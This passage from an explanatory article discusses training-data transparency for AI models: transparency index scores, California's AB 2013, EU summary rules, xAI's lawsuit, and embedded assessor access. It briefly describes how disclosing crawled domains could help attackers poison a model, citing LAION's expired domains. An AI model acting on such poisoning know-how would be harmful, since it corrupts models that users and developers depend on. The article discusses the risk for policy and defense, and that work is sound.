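| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |

The five indicators in the last column are the size of the data, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether outsiders can access it, and whether they could rebuild it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one point, for disclosing size, so at most two companies, IBM and Writer, disclosed the mix of languages. An investigator would want to know that mix first if a model did badly in Swahili, for example.

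None of the 13 developers adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell how much the overlap raised the scores. Even a perfect result on the index would leave some faults unexplained, because the index covers only the five largest sources for each way of getting data, and much of the text in a dialect may come from smaller ones.

The average score was 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but neither figure is directly comparable with the 2025 average. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) introduced 55 new indicators, revised 36 and left 9 unchanged, and several indicators became stricter. It also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored low. Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49. Stanford CRFM, the research center that hosts the index, says 30 percent of the companies it contacted for the 2025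 edition agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent a year earlier.

Some companies began disclosing less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation its training used, but in 2025 it did not. How much disclosure declined overall is much less certain.

The latest edition is from December 2025, but two newer surveys cover similar topics. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the documentation rules in the EU's AI Act. The average score was 26.9 out of 42. Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers designed to comply with the Act, scored highest, with 38. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Fully open models such as Olmo are still uncommon.

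### What California and the EU require

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems, including free ones, released to Californians since the start of 2022. It also applies to companies that substantially change another developer's model, for instance by fine-tuning it. The law exempts systems used only for security, aircraft operation or national defense.

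California law requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds and number of data points, and the dates of collection. Developers must also disclose whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether they used synthetic data, and whether and why they cleaned the data. They may give the size of the data as a range. The law sets no penalty of its own, but the state could enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

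The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's template asks for the main datasets, the types of data and the websites that supplied the most crawled content. A large company must list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount it took from each. Developers can give sizes in very broad ranges. One range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which would cover both *Hubble*'s 100-billion-token corpus and Olmo 3's web pool of about 8 trillion tokens.

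The EU requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

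### Testing the summaries

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published summaries for California. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and sorts their data into broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting the data around 2018. xAI also names broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material.

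Suppose someone wants to know why an OpenAI model misunderstands African American English. Public material almost certainly includes some of the dialect, but that category is too broad to show how much, or what the filters removed. The summary also groups OpenAI's systems together, so it can't show why one model does better than another.

It is no easier to tell whether a single document was used for training. If an illustrator deleted a drawing from the web in 2016, OpenAI's starting date makes it unlikely that the company's own crawler collected the original. But another site may have kept a copy, or OpenAI may have obtained an older archive. If the drawing is still online, the date doesn't rule out any of these sources.

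The next table compares what each kind of disclosure has to reveal. The last column assumes that the developer publishes the training data in full.

| Question | California summary | EU summary | Fully open data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a large website supply data? | Only if the developer names it as a source | Usually, if it is among the top domains | Yes |
| Was one page or drawing included? | No | No | Yes, by searching |
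| How much text was in a given dialect? | No | No | Yes, approximately, with a classifier |
| What did the filters remove? | Only whether and why the developer cleaned the data | Only general measures, such as removing illegal content | Only if the developer also releases the unfiltered data |

The summaries are more useful for other decisions. A patient who learns that a company trains on its users' conversations has a good reason not to type in a medical history. Hattingh (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that collection dates can help users recognize outdated answers, and that information about sources can help researchers assess bias, poisoning and test contamination. The source information would usually help researchers decide where to look first, but they would still need the data to find out what happened.

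### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. In its complaint, the company called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

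Hattingh doubts the first claim. A trade secret is information that gives a company an advantage because competitors don't know it, and courts protect specific instructions more readily than general descriptions. If xAI had invented a better way to filter text, it could disclose that it filters its data and still keep the method secret. But AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, and outsiders can't judge the value of information they haven't seen.

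The free-speech claim depends largely on which legal test the court applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. California told the appeals court that the required information is "classic commercial speech", according to *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (MLex, 2026). Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, courts are more lenient when a government makes companies publish plain, uncontroversial facts about their products.

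The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a brief supporting California. They compare the summary to an ingredient label and stress that xAI would write it in its own words. To xAI's complaint that the law is partly aimed at "biased" models, they reply that bias in data is a technical matter. For example, a traffic model that learns only from weekday commutes fails at weekends.

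The example is convincing for errors with a clear right answer, but people disagree about what a fair model should do with the web's stereotypes. AB 2013 requires developers to describe their data but not to call it biased, so that disagreement helps xAI less than it might seem to. Still, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court hearing the case, blocked another California disclosure law in 2024, which required social media companies to report on their content moderation, as Lawfare recounts.

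On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. The judge applied an intermediate level of scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. That same month, xAI (2026) argued in a Supreme Court brief in a different case that the Ninth Circuit's approach to compelled speech "has no limiting principle".

Ninth Circuit judges heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by November 28, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so even a ruling for California would leave xAI's constitutional claims undecided.

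California defends the law partly by arguing that a high-level summary reveals no secrets and that it helps people find the source of biases and limitations. But a summary too general to help a competitor may also be too general to explain a fault. If the state required enough detail to diagnose faults, xAI's objection would be stronger.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers and their defenders have four main reasons for keeping training data secret.

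The first is competition. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect. This is plausible, since developers spend heavily on choosing and filtering data. Wan and colleagues cite IBM's full disclosure as evidence that companies can choose to disclose. But IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, so its methods may be worth less to competitors than those of a leading laboratory.

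Commercial secrecy is a better reason to withhold a full training recipe than to withhold figures such as the amount of text in a dialect before and after filtering. Someone investigating how a model handles that dialect needs those figures, but they would be of little use to a competitor, who wants to know which sources and filters make a model better.

Copyright is the second reason. Wan and colleagues write that lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A company that names its sources may give future plaintiffs evidence. This risk helps explain the secrecy but doesn't justify it, because authors have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a company used their work. Lawsuits put a company that discloses its data at a disadvantage to competitors that don't, but a disclosure law that applies to all of them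 reduces that disadvantage.

Personal data is a stronger reason not to publish the whole corpus. Publishing it would expose private documents directly, as happened with CommonPool. Summaries and statistics avoid most of this exposure. A developer could also release fingerprints of its files, which would let people check whether the corpus contains an exact copy of a file they already have.

Finally, disclosure could help attackers poison a model by revealing which websites its developer collects data from, as the case of LAION's expired domain names showed. But LAION's public list also let researchers discover that weakness. A developer could also publish its list only after training ends, when it would be too late to help anyone poison that model, though the list might help them poison the next one if the sources stayed the same.

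Secrecy can hide safety measures as well as faults. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Without disclosure, the public can't tell whether a developer has removed it. A detailed list of the removed documents could help someone find them, which is a reason to combine a general public statement with a confidential check.

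### Whether developers can list every work

Another objection is that nobody could compile a full list of the works in a web-scale corpus. A single page may contain an article, a photograph and comments by fifty people, many of whom don't use their real names. The same poem may appear on hundreds of sites under different titles. Filtering may also remove the names and dates that would identify a work, and a company that buys data may not know where its supplier got it.

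In a copyright case against Meta, the plaintiffs pointed out that Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, from a span of 17 years, as training material for its AI. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge said the likelihood of Meta having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". If the judge is right, the list might be short because Meta's records are poor or because it did not search hard enough. The exchange doesn't show which, so it is weak evidence that a complete list is impossible.

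Authors may not need a list of the works in a training set. A list of web addresses is much easier to produce, and LAION published billions of addresses. A search tool is even better for checking a particular text. OLMoTrace can already search Olmo 2's training text, and nobody had to work out who wrote what first. An author could type in a distinctive sentence, and a similar tool for images could compare an illustrator's drawing with the training pictures.

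Such tools could miss reworded or heavily altered copies, but they would reveal less to competitors than a full list. A competitor could still learn a good deal by running millions of searches, but a developer could limit searches per person or return only the number of matches. AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list, and the EU's template does not require developers to build a search tool.

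### Confidential access for assessors

Developers could show a few outsiders information that is too sensitive to publish. Hattingh suggests that disclosure to regulators might satisfy part of the public interest in training data. The AI Act already works partly this way. Besides the public summary, most developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, covering where the data came from, how they selected it and how they looked for biases in it.

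Two companies have recently given outside organizations access by agreement. One is Anthropic, which announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but bank examiners have legal authority to demand records, while METR depends on Anthropic's consent.

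OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Neither kind of access necessarily includes the training data. Employee-like access may not, because a company may keep its pretraining corpus or its raters' records from many of its own employees. Whether OpenAI gives assessors training data depends on the scope of each agreement. An assessor's report should therefore specify which data the assessor could search, because finding no problem means much less if the assessor saw only the finished model.

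An assessor with full access could trace a fault in how a model handles a dialect through every stage of training without exposing personal data to the public, but only if someone decided to look for it. The organizations in these agreements are known mainly for studying dangerous capabilities, deception and the internal workings of models, so they may not prioritize dialects or one person's leaked address.

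Public data lets people look for problems that neither the company nor its assessors thought to check for. The Stanford researchers, for example, didn't need LAION's permission to look for illegal images. Public data also lets a second group repeat the first group's work and correct its mistakes, which is hard when only a few approved people can see the evidence.

Publishing figures about the data and letting an assessor inspect it can support each other. A developer could publish the amount of text in each major language and dialect before and after every filter, and an assessor could check those figures against the data. Readers could then see whether a filter had removed an unusual share of the text in a dialect, without the developer releasing any of the corpus.
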